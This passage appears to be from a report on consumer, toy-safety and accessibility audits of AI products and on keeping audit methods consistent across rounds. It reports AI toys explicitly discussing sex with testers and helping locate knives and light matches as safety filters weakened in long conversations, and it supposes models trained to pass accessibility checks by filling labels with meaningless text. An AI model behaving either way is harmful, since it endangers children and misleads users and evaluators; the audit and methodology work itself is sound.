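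Wilson is right that a small test can prove that a fault exists, which is often enough for a warning to consumers. A table of scores to the nearest percentage point needs more evidence. Which? could have asked each question several times and published the spread of scores to show how much of the gap between Gemini and Copilot was due to chance.

Some Which? articles are not part of a repeated series of tests. *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?* reports a single conversation on 10 March 2026, in which a writer who specialises in savings asked the free version of ChatGPT for the best savings rate and followed up with more questions.

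### Putting a price on a mistake

The broadcasters' graders had to decide whether an error could materially mislead a reader. Consumer testers can often ask, more concretely, how much money the reader would lose.

Which? opened its article with the best-known example from the September test, a question about ISAs, British accounts whose returns are tax-free. Savers could put in up to £20,000 a year, but Which? asked, "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice on investing the full amount, which could have led a saver to break the tax authority's rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure, and Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000. Meta AI's answer was among the better ones, although it was the worst tool overall.

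A saver who followed this mistaken advice would keep the £5,000 and lose only the tax protection on it. At 4% interest, £5,000 earns £200 a year, on which somebody paying tax at 20% would owe at most £40. The saver would also have to sort out the excess payment, and the tax could be higher on investments that grew quickly.

A less well-known mistake from the money test could cost far more. Which? asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions, without mentioning that the user was in Britain. ChatGPT and Gemini both gave insurers' look-back period as 60 to 180 days, but British insurers generally ask about conditions from at least the past two to five years. A traveller who relied on the shorter period might fail to declare an illness, and an insurer might then refuse to pay a hospital bill.

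The cost of other errors is easy to look up. In the September test, ChatGPT and Perplexity answered a question about tax refunds with links to both the free government service and companies that charge high fees. All the tools' answers on flight compensation were too favourable to airlines, suggesting that passengers could claim only if the airline was at fault. An airline has to prove that the cause was extraordinary, and even then it may owe money if it could reasonably have done more to get passengers to their destination.

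The Which? scores do not account for these costs. An answer that could leave a traveller with a hospital bill can lose as many marks as one that costs a saver £40. Weighting questions by the likely loss would be difficult, because the testers would have to guess how many people follow the advice, but even a rough estimate of the loss beside each serious error would help readers more than a more precise score.

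### The same question, a different right answer

The correct answer to a consumer question often depends on where the consumer lives, whereas most of the broadcasters' questions, such as who the pope is, had the same answer everywhere. When CPRC in Australia asked Google Bard about the feverish child, Bard suggested a poison helpline in the United States. Which? found that several tools overlooked that the law can differ between parts of the United Kingdom, so even a single country may need more than one marking guide.

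Coalition members can therefore share questions, but each needs its own expert to write a marking guide that covers local law, products and phone numbers. The work is worth doing because it would show whether an assistant that gives sound advice in one country gives users in another country advice that doesn't apply there. Consumers International came close to testing this. It noticed that the strength of medical disclaimers varied with the respondent's location, but it had too few respondents in each country to investigate much further.

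The right answers also go out of date. In the money test, Copilot and AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, and ChatGPT directed users to a pensions service that no longer exists. When asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that did not exist. The right answer to that question can change within a week or two, so testers would need a new marking guide each time they asked it. A question on how equity release works (a way for older homeowners to borrow against their homes) would stay usable for much longer, but all five tools answered it fairly well, so it does little to distinguish them.

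### Tests of AI toys

Some consumer groups have begun testing toys that contain a chatbot. The US PIRG Education Fund, part of a network of American consumer groups, has published a yearly toy safety report for four decades. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025, was the first to include AI toys. The researchers bought four toys but could test only three, because the fourth, Robot MINI, could not stay connected to the internet for long enough. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, they examined inappropriate content, features that encourage children to keep playing or grow attached, privacy, and parental controls.

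Only the first of these resembles the tests of chatbots. A toy could answer every question perfectly and still do badly on the others, by recording a child's voice without good reason or pressing the child to keep playing when it is time to stop.

PIRG published further tests in December 2025, which Harding (2025) describes in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. In November 2026 it published tests of seven toys. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), the GoLabs AI Panda and Alilo's talking bunny did worst. Both talked about sex in explicit terms and helped the researchers locate dangerous objects. The $120 panda listed ten places to look for knives in the home and explained how to light a match.

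The toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on. Neither the Which? tests nor the broadcasters' could have found this fault, because the researchers started a new conversation for each question. This makes answers easier to compare, but children talk to a toy for as long as it amuses them. Long conversations are harder to repeat because each thing the researcher says depends on the toy's last reply, so two testers who begin with the same line may soon be having different conversations.

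PIRG's work is the closest that consumer groups have come to a recurring test, probably because its report appears every year before Christmas. The report comes out regardless of interest in AI, so another round needs no new justification. However, PIRG is a single organisation, and the toys it tests change with the market. A comparison of three toys in 2025 with seven in 2026 is weak evidence of whether AI toys in general are getting safer. The Alilo bunny is more useful for comparison because PIRG had already tested it for the December 2025 report.

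PIRG does not sell toys, and it does not reject AI for children altogether. The National (2025) reports that it sees possible benefits in personalised help with learning. Its findings can also have quick effects. After its November 2025 report, OpenAI suspended the maker of Kumma, a talking bear (OPB, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, 2025).

In January 2026, Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies young people and technology, published *AI Toys*, an assessment of three products, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. Its staff tested the toys with accounts set to ages 6 to 13, judged 27% of the outputs unsuitable for children and rated the overall risk "unacceptable". The organisation advises against such toys for children under 5 and urges "extreme caution" between 6 and 13, Klein reports in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026).

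The 27% figure depends heavily on what the testers chose to say. Testers trying to get bad answers will get more of them than a child asking about dinosaurs, so the figure does not measure the share of bad answers an ordinary child would hear. It is also not comparable with PIRG's results, which come from different toys and conversations.

### When the tester has its own AI adviser

Some consumer organisations now compete directly with AI assistants, whereas PIRG does not compete with the toys it tests. Euroconsumers launched its first AI agents in 2025, according to its *Activities 2025 Overview*. One of its products, Ollie, answers questions from members in Spain, Belgium, Italy and Portugal, using only the organisations' own articles, tests and research. People can ask a limited number of questions for free before they have to join.

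There is a good case for such a product. Many of the faults that Which? found came from poor sources, such as old forum threads and American websites, and a tool limited to tested local material should avoid most of them. Ollie's makers are also fairly careful. In an interview published by Euroconsumers (2026), its chief product officer, Arnaud Massaert, said the group could not take the risk in some areas, such as legal questions.

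But Ollie gives Euroconsumers a new reason to want other assistants to do badly. In the same interview, Massaert argued that general AI models sometimes give inaccurate or outdated information, and that people need a trusted ally for some questions. That may be true, but the argument also helps sell Ollie. If Euroconsumers repeated its vacuum cleaner test today and found ChatGPT wrong in all four countries, that result would also promote Ollie.

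Consumer organisations have long faced a similar conflict, because they sell advice while warning people about bad free advice. Euroconsumers already had an interest in keeping its members in 2023, but now its own product is the same kind as the one it tests. ICRT's independence rules for its members do not obviously cover a tester with its own product in the market. There may be a second conflict if Ollie runs on a model from a company that Euroconsumers might test, but the interview does not name the supplier.

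The problem could spread. Consumers International has announced an AI Advocacy Lab to help its members influence AI policy, and the plans include a fund for members to adopt AI in their own work. Much of that work will be harmless, such as sorting complaints, but a future coalition would need to know which of its members offer the public a chatbot.

Massaert also said that lists from ChatGPT would probably give similar results to Ollie's, though without the narrative or context. This was an impression, not a test result, but it deserves some weight because it is unfavourable to his own product. A consumer organisation with no AI adviser of its own could check it by putting the same questions to both tools and hiding the tools' names from the graders. Euroconsumers already scores Ollie's conversations for quality and accuracy, and it could publish those scores as a first step.

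## Accessibility: testing the web pages that AI models write

The AI Model Accessibility Checker (AIMAC) needs no human graders, whereas the broadcasters needed 271 journalists to grade one round of their audit. A complete AIMAC run costs about $150.

AIMAC counts the barriers that disabled people would meet on AI-written web pages. Many blind people, for example, use a screen reader, which is software that reads a page aloud. If the code behind a button gives it no name, the screen reader can announce only that there is a button. A popular model that regularly makes this mistake could put it on many websites.

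One charity, the Global Accessibility Awareness Day (GAAD) Foundation, and one company, ServiceNow, launched AIMAC on 15 May 2025. According to the foundation's *Global Accessibility Awareness Day (GAAD) Foundation Launches AI Accessibility Checker with ServiceNow* (2025), the charity hosts the code and ServiceNow supports the project. Joe Devon, one of the charity's founders, built the checker, and Eamon McErlean, ServiceNow's head of accessibility, championed it. AIMAC tests the code that models write rather than whole consumer products.

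ServiceNow has a commercial interest in accessibility. In a podcast about the project by McErlean and Devon, McErlean said that the company wants to be known as a leader in the field and that accessibility can be a competitive advantage. None of the 37 models on the January 2026 leaderboard is ServiceNow's, so the company did not test its own models, but the test also leaves out the AI features in its software. The partners decided at the start to give the checker away for free. This conflict of interest looks milder than that of a consumer organisation testing rivals to its own chatbot.

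### From a prompt to a score

AIMAC gives each model two sets of instructions, neither of which mentions accessibility. The first is always the same and tells the model that it is the lead web developer at a digital agency and must create a one-page website. The second names one of 28 categories, such as sports or real estate, and adds details picked at random from a pool.

AIMAC then opens the finished page in a real browser and runs axe-core, a free program from the accessibility company Deque. Axe-core checks for breaches of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the international standard for making web pages usable by disabled people. AIMAC tests against version 2.2 at level AA, the middle of three levels and the one accessibility laws usually require.

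A critical fault, such as a form field with no label, costs 5 points. A serious fault, such as text too faint against its background, costs 2. Repeats of the same fault cost less, and McErlean and Devon publish the formula for each type of fault on a page:

points = base × (1 + k × log₂ N)

N is the number of times the fault appears, and the base is 5 or 2. The value of k is 0.75 for critical faults, 0.5 for most serious ones and 0.33 for low contrast. The points for all fault types add up to the page's "debt", so zero is the best possible score. A model's overall debt is the median debt of its 28 pages.

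In the podcast, Devon opened the sports page by GPT 5.2 Pro, that model's worst. It had one critical fault, a component without the inner parts that its code promises to a screen reader, and 25 serious faults. If all 25 were low contrast, the sum goes like this:

- **Critical:** 5 × (1 + 0.75 × log₂ 1) = 5, because log₂ 1 is zero.
- **Low contrast:** 2 × (1 + 0.33 × log₂ 25) = 2 × (1 + 0.33 × 4.64) = 5.1.
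- **Total:** about 10.1, against the 10.0 that Devon read out.

Without the discount for repeats, the page would have scored 55. The discount exists because one badly chosen colour can produce dozens of identical faults that a developer can fix by changing one line.

### The leaderboard of January 2026

The last full leaderboard with a clear date is from 19 January 2026. OpenAI models took the top four places. The table shows a selection of the 37 models.

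| Rank | Company | Model | Cost of 28 pages | Median debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI | GPT 5.2 Pro | $95.45 | 2.77 |
| 2 | OpenAI | GPT 5.2 Codex | $1.94 | 3.05 |
| 5 | MiniMax | MiniMax M1 | $0.82 | 3.78 |
| 11 | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | $2.14 | 4.47 |
| 12 | OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | $0.10 | 4.51 |
| 19 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6.20 | 4.78 |
| 25 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | $19.92 | 7.06 |
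| 37 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | $3.35 | 10.65 |

Price was a poor predictor of quality. Anthropic's cheapest model did better than its two more expensive ones, and Google's flagship model came last. McErlean and Devon point out that Google includes axe-core in its own testing tool, Lighthouse, so it had the means to do better.

The logarithm makes the scores hard to interpret at a glance. Under the formula, a page with three low-contrast items and no other fault scores 3.05, and a page with fourteen scores 4.51. These are also the scores of the models in second and twelfth place. A gap of about 1.5 points can therefore mean nearly five times as many faults, or one extra fault of a different kind.

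Each category score also comes from a single page. In AIMAC's *Technology and Computing* category, Claude Opus 4.5 has a debt of 18.24, four times the 4.51 of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. Axe-core found 33 serious faults and three critical ones on the Opus page, and 14 serious faults on Sonnet's. If the three critical faults were all of one type, they account for almost 11 of the 18 points. In the *Society* category, the two models nearly tie, at 4.94 and 4.85. Sonnet did better overall, but the medians differ by about two points, so the much larger gap in *Technology and Computing* may be due in large part to one page that happened to be bad.

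McErlean and Devon report that the top two and bottom four places held steady when they varied the set-up, which seems to mean the scoring, while places 6 to 16 shifted more. Asking each model for several pages per category would better test how much the ranking depends on luck, and most of the models cost less than a dollar to run.

### Later runs and saved results

AIMAC has continued to add models, and its *Automotive* covers 42, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. *Automotive* is undated, but it compares the models with a figure for real car websites that is too recent for the January run to have used, so it probably dates from March 2026 or later. Newer models have since replaced these too.

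GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.3 Codex both scored a perfect zero for their automotive pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 28.63 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 21.49, so this time the smaller model did worse. The formula gave Opus the lower debt even though each page had eight critical faults and the Opus page had 30 serious faults to Sonnet's eight. One explanation that fits the scores is that Opus made one critical mistake eight times, while Sonnet made two different ones.

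This ranking makes sense for a developer, because one repeated mistake is usually quicker to fix than two separate ones. But a blind visitor to the Opus page still encounters all eight errors. "Debt" is a good name for the score, since it reflects the work needed to fix a page more closely than the trouble the page causes its readers.

AIMAC does not routinely retest old models. Devon said in the podcast that it reuses saved results for any model it has already tested, and that the team should probably rerun everything once a month. The project's update notes list the models added and removed in January but give no rule for rerunning the rest if the method changes. The team could rescore saved pages under a new formula, but new prompts would require new pages. A run costs $150, of which GPT 5.2 Pro accounts for $95, so a monthly rerun would be cheap compared with any other audit in this field.

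### Two checks from companies with products to sell

Microsoft's *A11y LLM Eval report* evaluates the same problem. Eight models each attempted 32 web-building tasks five times, and the tasks again did not mention accessibility. Microsoft sells GitHub Copilot, the coding tool it used to run the test, and has invested heavily in OpenAI, whose models took the first three places.

The evaluation is useful because it adds hand-written tests to axe-core's rules. One test checks whether the code connects the help text for a group of checkboxes to the boxes, so that a screen reader can announce the two together. In one version of that task, all 40 samples failed this test. A sample passes only if it fails no checks, and just 12% passed.

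| Model | Pass rate (%) | Axe-core failures per sample | Hand-written test failures per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 25 | 0.26 | 1.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 0.36 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 0.24 | 1.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 3.56 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 8 | 1.30 | 1.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 8.81 | 1.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 6 | 1.32 | 2.05 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 3.64 | 2.27 |

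The pass rates agree with AIMAC that OpenAI's models do best by default. But the two right-hand columns tell quite different stories. By axe-core alone, Opus 4.7 has about 15 times as many failures as GPT-5.4. On the hand-written tests it has the fewest of all eight models. Low contrast makes up 89% of the axe-core failures, so much of OpenAI's lead on AIMAC, which uses only axe-core, may come from choosing readable colours. That matters to people with poor eyesight but makes no difference to somebody who cannot see the page. (Colour is not the whole story, since GPT 5.2 Pro had only four critical faults across its 28 AIMAC pages, against an average of 16.)

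Pass rates in Microsoft's evaluation also depended heavily on the model's instructions. Michael Fairchild, the Microsoft employee behind the evaluation, reports that adding the sentence "All output MUST be accessible" raised the pass rate from 12% to 37%. Fuller instructions raised it to 60%. With a detailed guide and a second turn in which the model reviewed its own work, the rate reached 86%, but this used more than five times as much input text. In *AI-generated accessibility, an update*, Fairchild also warns against comparing these scores with those from his previous round, in which GPT-5.2 reached 41%, because the tasks changed and the tests became stricter.

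These gains make AIMAC's leaderboard hard to use for choosing a product such as a website builder. AIMAC sends its own instructions to the models through OpenRouter, a service for programmers. A company that sells a website builder writes different instructions, and a line or two about accessibility could make a product built on a low-ranked model more accessible than one built on the top-ranked model.

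The other check comes from Evinced, which sells accessibility-testing software. It had Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each build a board game catalogue in three programming set-ups, then ran axe-core and its own scanner on the nine results. The catalogues averaged 47 defects each, 21 of them critical. GPT 5.1 produced 8 defects in plain JavaScript and 90 in the Svelte framework.

Evinced does not separate the two scanners' findings, so readers can't tell how many faults its own product added to those axe-core found. It also has a reason to find many faults, and it uses its own definition of "critical". Still, the jump from 8 to 90 is too large to ignore. AIMAC tests models only on single pages, and a model that writes these well may do much worse on an application.

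### Barriers that software misses

Automated checkers find only some of the barriers on a page. HTTP Archive, a project that surveys millions of websites, cites a comparison of popular tools in which each detected less than half of the accessibility errors. *Evaluating the Feasibility of LLM-Based Automation of Manual WCAG Compliance Testing*, a conference paper by van de Hoef et al., cites an experiment in which Lighthouse found 24% of the faults that researchers had planted. That result depends on which faults they chose, but Lighthouse runs on axe-core, as AIMAC does, so AIMAC may also miss many faults.

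McErlean and Devon list keyboard navigation, the order in which a screen reader moves through a page, and real-world usability among the things AIMAC cannot test, and they say that manual testing is still necessary.

On their podcast, Jennison Asuncion, the charity's other founder, who is blind, tried two AI-written pages with a screen reader. On a real estate page by Gemini 3 Flash Preview, he came to a field that the software announced only as an edit box containing 500000. He couldn't tell whether this was a price, or what would happen if he changed it. Later, moving through the same part of the page line by line, he heard "loan amount" just before the number. The label was on the page, but the code had not attached it to the field.

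AIMAC treats a missing label as critical because it can stop a screen reader user completely. This one confused Asuncion and took him some time, but he got past it. On a sports page by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, he found a league table with columns headed "W", "PCT" and "STRK", and was not sure what "W" stood for. WCAG requires pages to explain abbreviations only at its strictest level, AAA, so a test at level AA would not penalise the page for this. These two pages show that the points for a fault can be a poor match for the trouble it causes, but they were picked for their faults and so cannot give an error rate.

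Disabled users can also show that a suspected problem hardly matters. AIMAC counted the long dashes in each model's pages, because some screen readers announce every one. GPT 5.2 Pro's pages had 764. When the team asked screen reader users, they said the dashes were not a practical problem, and the team left them out of the ranking.

A page can also pass an accessibility check without being accessible. Every informative image needs a text description for people who cannot see it, and a checker can easily confirm that a description exists. *Measuring the Semantic Accessibility Gap in LLM-Generated Web UIs* gives the example of an image described only as "image", which passes every automated check but is useless to someone hearing the description read aloud. The paper examines 300 AI-written interfaces, using a model judge, an AI model that rates answers in place of a person, to look for similarly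 uninformative descriptions, links and labels.

It is unclear whether model judges are good enough. In the experiment with planted faults, GPT-4o found 88% of them when given tailored prompts. But in *Identifying Accessibility Data Gaps in CodeGen Models*, Gustafson describes trying a model judge with a detailed rubric, getting poor results, and going back to reviewing the code by hand. The tasks were different, since finding planted examples of known faults is easier than reviewing whatever a model writes.

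This matters more if AI companies start to train for the test. AIMAC's random details create hundreds of billions of possible prompts per category, so a company could not prepare by memorising pages. But it could run axe-core on millions of practice pages and reward the model for clean results. McErlean and Devon more or less encourage this by advising companies to test the same way AIMAC does. They consider a perfect score the bare minimum and plan harder benchmarks.

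Such training would be welcome up to a point, because readable colours and labelled fields help people however a model learned to produce them. But a model might learn to fill every label with text, whether or not the text means anything, and AIMAC would record that as a success. Having disabled testers review a sample of pages in each round would catch this problem.

### The WebAIM Million

The longest series in this field does not test AI at all. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, has scanned the home pages of the top million websites every year since February 2019. WebAIM (2019) ran the scan a second time that August. The scans use WAVE, WebAIM's own automated checker. Ott lists the share of home pages on which WAVE detected at least one WCAG failure:

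| 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.8% | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.8% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 95.9% |

WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* reports that the average number of errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1 in the 2026 scan. The failure rate had also risen in 2020, and errors per page rose by 13.6% in 2024. Part of the 2024 rise may be due to a change in the list of sites, from one that drew on several rankings (WebAIM, 2023) to the Tranco ranking (WebAIM, 2024). Given these earlier increases, *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026), from the web agency Agiledrop, oversimplifies when it describes the 2026 result as a reversal after six straight years of improvement.

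Web pages have also grown. Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* gives an average of 1,437 elements per home page, up from 1,257 a year earlier. Errors per element therefore fell slightly, even though errors per page rose to 56. WebAIM (2025) warns against taking comfort in a lower error rate, because extra harmless code lowers the rate without removing any of the errors that visitors face.

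The survey does not identify which pages an AI model wrote, so it cannot show whether AI caused the rise in 2026. Evinced argues that training on inaccessible AI-written pages will lead the next models to write more of them, which may be right but cannot be tested with the survey's data either.

### Do AI models write better pages than people?

AIMAC took its 28 categories from the WebAIM Million and compares the two sets of results. For car websites, it reports that pages written by AI models had 75.3% fewer detected issues than real sites. The figure is 76.9% for technology and 65.3% for society.

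These percentages compare counts from two programs. The automotive figure, for example, compares 15.0 axe-core violations with 60.6 WAVE errors. AIMAC states this beside the claim, but the two tools have different rules and count differently, so the percentages have no clear meaning.

AIMAC's pages are also newly written, single-page sites with placeholder images, whereas real home pages accumulate years of additions by different people. Many real home pages also carry advertising, which WebAIM associates with more errors. An AI model asked to add a feature to an old shopping site would start with many of these problems.

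A comparison no sounder than AIMAC's could lead to the opposite conclusion, that AI models are hardly better than people. Evinced found an average of 47 defects per AI-built application, which is close to the 51 errors per real page that WebAIM found in 2025.

AI models probably do better on some faults. WebAIM found images without text descriptions on 55.5% of home pages in 2025, but missing descriptions are not among AIMAC's six most common faults. Devon said in the podcast that he did not think any model had left them out, though he later pointed out that the Gemini sports page had team logos without descriptions, which Asuncion's screen reader had skipped. AIMAC could measure the overall difference by running axe-core, which is free, on a few thousand of the public home pages in WebAIM's list.

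### Testing the assistants themselves

AIMAC, Microsoft and Evinced all test what AI models build for other people to use. These tests don't show whether a disabled person can use the AI assistant itself. A blind user of ChatGPT needs to know when an answer has finished, where it starts, and which of several unlabelled icons would copy it. Somebody who controls a computer by voice needs every button to have a name that can be spoken. These features are part of the deployed product, so a test of the underlying model cannot assess them.

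AIMAC also does not grade what models say about disability. A model could write a fully accessible page for a charity and then give a wheelchair user wrong advice about their rights on a flight. The Which? method of expert marking would suit advice like this, provided some of the experts were disabled.

A coalition of disability organisations would be well placed to run both tests. Its members could ask people who use screen readers, magnifiers or voice control to attempt the same tasks on each assistant, such as attaching a document or correcting a misheard question, and record who finished and how long it took. McErlean writes that voice assistants may also need different settings for people with speech impairments. Axe-core cannot check whether an assistant recognises the speech of somebody with a stammer, so the coalition would have to recruit and pay people to test this, and a round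 would cost much more than $150.

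## Keeping the method the same from round to round

AIMAC scores every page with the same formula, so inconsistent grading cannot change a model's score. Audits of answers in ordinary language have no such formula. Between rounds, six things can change besides the product itself: the questions, the version and price tier, the user's place and language, the raters, the scoring rules, and the coalition's membership. Any of them can move the result by several percentage points, as much as a real improvement might.

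### Anchor questions

Suppose a coalition asks 40 questions in its first round and finds faults in 40% of the answers. For the second round it keeps 20 of the questions and replaces the other 20. The fault rate falls from 40% to 30% on the questions it kept and is 45% on the new ones. The headline figure is the average of the two, 37.5%.

The products improved by 10 points on the questions that stayed the same, but the headline fault rate fell by only 2.5 points, probably because the new questions were harder. If the fault rate on the new questions had been 60%, the headline rate would have risen to 45% even though the products were getting better.

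The 20 repeated questions are anchor questions. A coalition that uses them can publish two figures, one for all the questions and one for the change on the anchors. But the anchors fill half the places, which leaves fewer for new topics. Anchors also need plenty of answers. If one assistant answers each anchor once, a fall in faulty answers from 40% to 30% is a fall from eight to six, which could easily be chance. If all the broadcasters put the 20 anchors to four assistants, they would get about 1,840 answers, a far more useful sample.

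Anchor questions work badly for news because the true answer changes. "Who is the Pope?" had a new answer within weeks of Francis's death. Even when the answer settles, the question may get easier. The EBU and BBC asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake while the toll was still recent news, and 47% of the answers had a significant issue other than sourcing. The toll is no longer recent news, and newer models' training data probably includes it, so a better result today would mostly reflect the age of the story.

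Auditors can repeat the type of question instead of the wording, for instance by asking in every round about the death toll of a disaster in the past fortnight. This keeps the task similar, but some disasters are better reported than others, so the results are less comparable between rounds.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI models by the evaluation group Forum AI, is the nearest existing example of anchors in news. Of its 3,135 prompts, 2,063 are "evergreen" and stay the same from one cycle to the next. The rest cover current events, and the group replaces about 500 prompts a month. This split is sensible, but the two parts test partly different skills, so an assistant could improve on the lasting political questions and still do very badly on breaking news such as an earthquake.

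### Published questions and secret ones

Publishing the questions lets readers judge whether they were fair. It also lets AI companies train their models on them, perhaps by accident, or fix just the answers that embarrassed them. Outsiders have little chance of finding out whether this has happened. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 AI companies on what they disclose, and none revealed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

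A coalition can protect itself by keeping some of its anchors secret. If the fault rate falls from 40% to 20% on the published anchors but only from 40% to 35% on the secret ones, most of the improvement is probably confined to questions the company could have read.

Keeping questions secret means that readers have to trust questions they cannot see. To help with this, the coalition can deposit a copy with a university and publish each secret question when it is retired. The questions also become less secret with use, because outside testers have to type them into the product, which sends them to the company. If 22 organisations enter the same 30 questions within a fortnight, an employee who looked for them could probably find them. Replacing a few secret questions in every round would be prudent.

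### Versions, tiers and settings

Each audit of a deployed product should test the model the public is using at the time, even if the company has changed models since the last round. But testers should access the product the same way in every round, with the same price tier, the same settings and the same rule on whether to start a new chat for each question.

Changing one setting can greatly alter an audit's results. Over 14 days in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues put 2,100 questions based on the same day's BBC reporting to six chatbots (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). The chatbots in one comparison scored between 89% and 97% with web search on, and between 51% and 61% with it off. If a coalition tested with search on in one year and accepted a default of "off" in the next, it would report a collapse in quality caused entirely by its own change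 of method.

Product tiers raise the same problem. The EBU and BBC write that "this time" they used the free versions, which suggests that the BBC did not use them throughout its first round. When a tier or default has to change, the best remedy is to test the old and new set-ups in the same week with the same questions. This doubles the work for that product and is possible only while the old set-up still exists.

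Testers can keep good records fairly easily by noting the date, tier, settings and any model name on the screen, and by saving a screenshot. They can't rely on the companies to fill in the gaps later. Wan and colleagues found that all 13 companies published a log of changes to their models, but six disclosed no protocol for naming and retiring versions.

The choice of day may not matter much. Suzgun and colleagues asked each chatbot 150 questions a day, and GPT-5's daily scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Chance alone would produce about that much variation in a sample of 150, so there is little sign that the product's underlying performance changed from day to day.

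### Places, languages and members

All six of those chatbots were least accurate in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. They often answered Hindi questions from English sources. For example, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language maritime sources gave 10% to 12%.

A new member can change a coalition's headline figure even when no product has changed. In the same figures, the five other services averaged about 90%, and adding the Hindi service lowers the average to 88%. The error rate therefore rises from about 10% to 12%, or by nearly a fifth.

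Losing one member affects the overall result less in a large coalition. If the broadcaster with the highest fault rate, 67%, had dropped out, the overall fault rate would have fallen only from 45% to about 44%. In a coalition of five, a departure like that could change the overall rate by several percentage points.

When the members change between rounds, a coalition can publish a separate figure for those that took part in both. The EBU and BBC did this by comparing the BBC's results from the two rounds, the only such comparison available to them. But the returning members may be a small and unusual group, since members with more staff are probably more likely to return.

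Members also need to keep their translations and reuse them, because "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" becomes a different question if a new translator chooses a milder word for "dictator". Testing from the same countries is harder than keeping translations, because each country requires either a person there or a local internet address.

### How far two raters agree

Rater agreement is easy to overstate, because two people who graded at random would still agree on many answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 answers:

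| | Rater B: significant | Rater B: not significant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: significant | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Rater A: not significant | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers. Each calls 40% of the answers significant, so by chance they would both say "significant" on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of them and both say "not significant" on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Their expected agreement is therefore 52%. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they actually achieved:

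κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.58 counts as "moderate".

When faults are rare, kappa can be low even though raters agree on almost every answer. If two raters both find a fault in one answer, both pass 95, and disagree on four, again split evenly, they agree 96% of the time but their kappa is only 0.31. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of AI coding agents, one AI grader's kappa with human annotators was 0.85 on one criterion but just below zero on two others where violations were sparse.

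If AI products improve between rounds, faults will become rarer, and kappa may fall even if the raters are as consistent as before. A coalition should therefore publish the four counts in the table as well as the kappa.

Experts in *NewsBench* agreed least on factual accuracy. Wilde and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can handle more than two raters. It was 0.83 on what type of source an answer cited, 0.72 on political neutrality, and 0.39 on whether a claim was true. The experts mostly disagreed about how strict to be. For instance, they could reasonably differ on how much evidence "most" requires in the claim that "most states" openly see a serious problem with the legitimacy of the UN Security Council. The broadcasters' accuracy grades could therefore be among the least consistent, even though they may be the least affected by self-interest.

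Measuring agreement between graders would have taken the broadcasters little extra work. Grading a tenth of their 2,709 answers twice would have meant 271 extra reviews, or one for each journalist. Fourteen of the 22 broadcasters shared a working language with at least one other, so they could have swapped answers for grading. A swap between the BBC and DW would have helped show whether DW's higher fault rate came from its answers or its graders.

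### Archived answers

Raters can agree closely with each other and still become stricter as a group between rounds, perhaps because they have read about AI errors all year or because the coalition has hired new people. Briefings and checks like the broadcasters' help keep grades consistent within a round, but they cannot show whether standards have shifted since the last one.

To check whether raters have become stricter or more lenient, a coalition can mix unlabelled answers from the first round in with the new ones. Suppose it reuses 400 old answers, of which the first raters marked 160 (40%) as having a significant problem. If the new raters mark 192 of them (48%), they are stricter by about eight percentage points. If the published rate then rose from 40% to 42%, the products probably improved, because the first raters would have marked roughly 34% of the new answers.

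The check needs a fair number of answers. If individual raters disagree on a fifth of them, as in the example above, a shift of less than about nine points could be chance with 100 archived answers. With 400 answers, that threshold falls to between four and five points. At the broadcasters' pace of ten answers per journalist, rating 400 answers would take 40 journalists.

It is also hard to hide which answers are old. The broadcasters' journalists saw the date of each answer, and a date from last year would identify an old one. The check therefore works best on questions whose answers have not changed, where the coalition can leave the date off. The raters will also need the web pages that the answers cited. Pages change and disappear, so a coalition planning another round should save copies as well as links.

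### Scoring rules and question formats

Suzgun and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with five options, so their scores can't be compared directly with the broadcasters' much worse results. The best systems they tested scored above 90%. On 6 April 2026 the researchers asked one day's questions both with and without the options, which gave them 850 pairs of answers. Average accuracy was 86.9% with the options and about 71% without them. The strongest systems lost 11 to 13 points and the weakest lost 22.

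The check covered only one day, and three AI models graded the free responses. Still, a 16-point drop is large enough to hide most plausible improvements between rounds. The chatbots ranked the same in both formats, so changing the format seems to affect products' rankings less than their scores.

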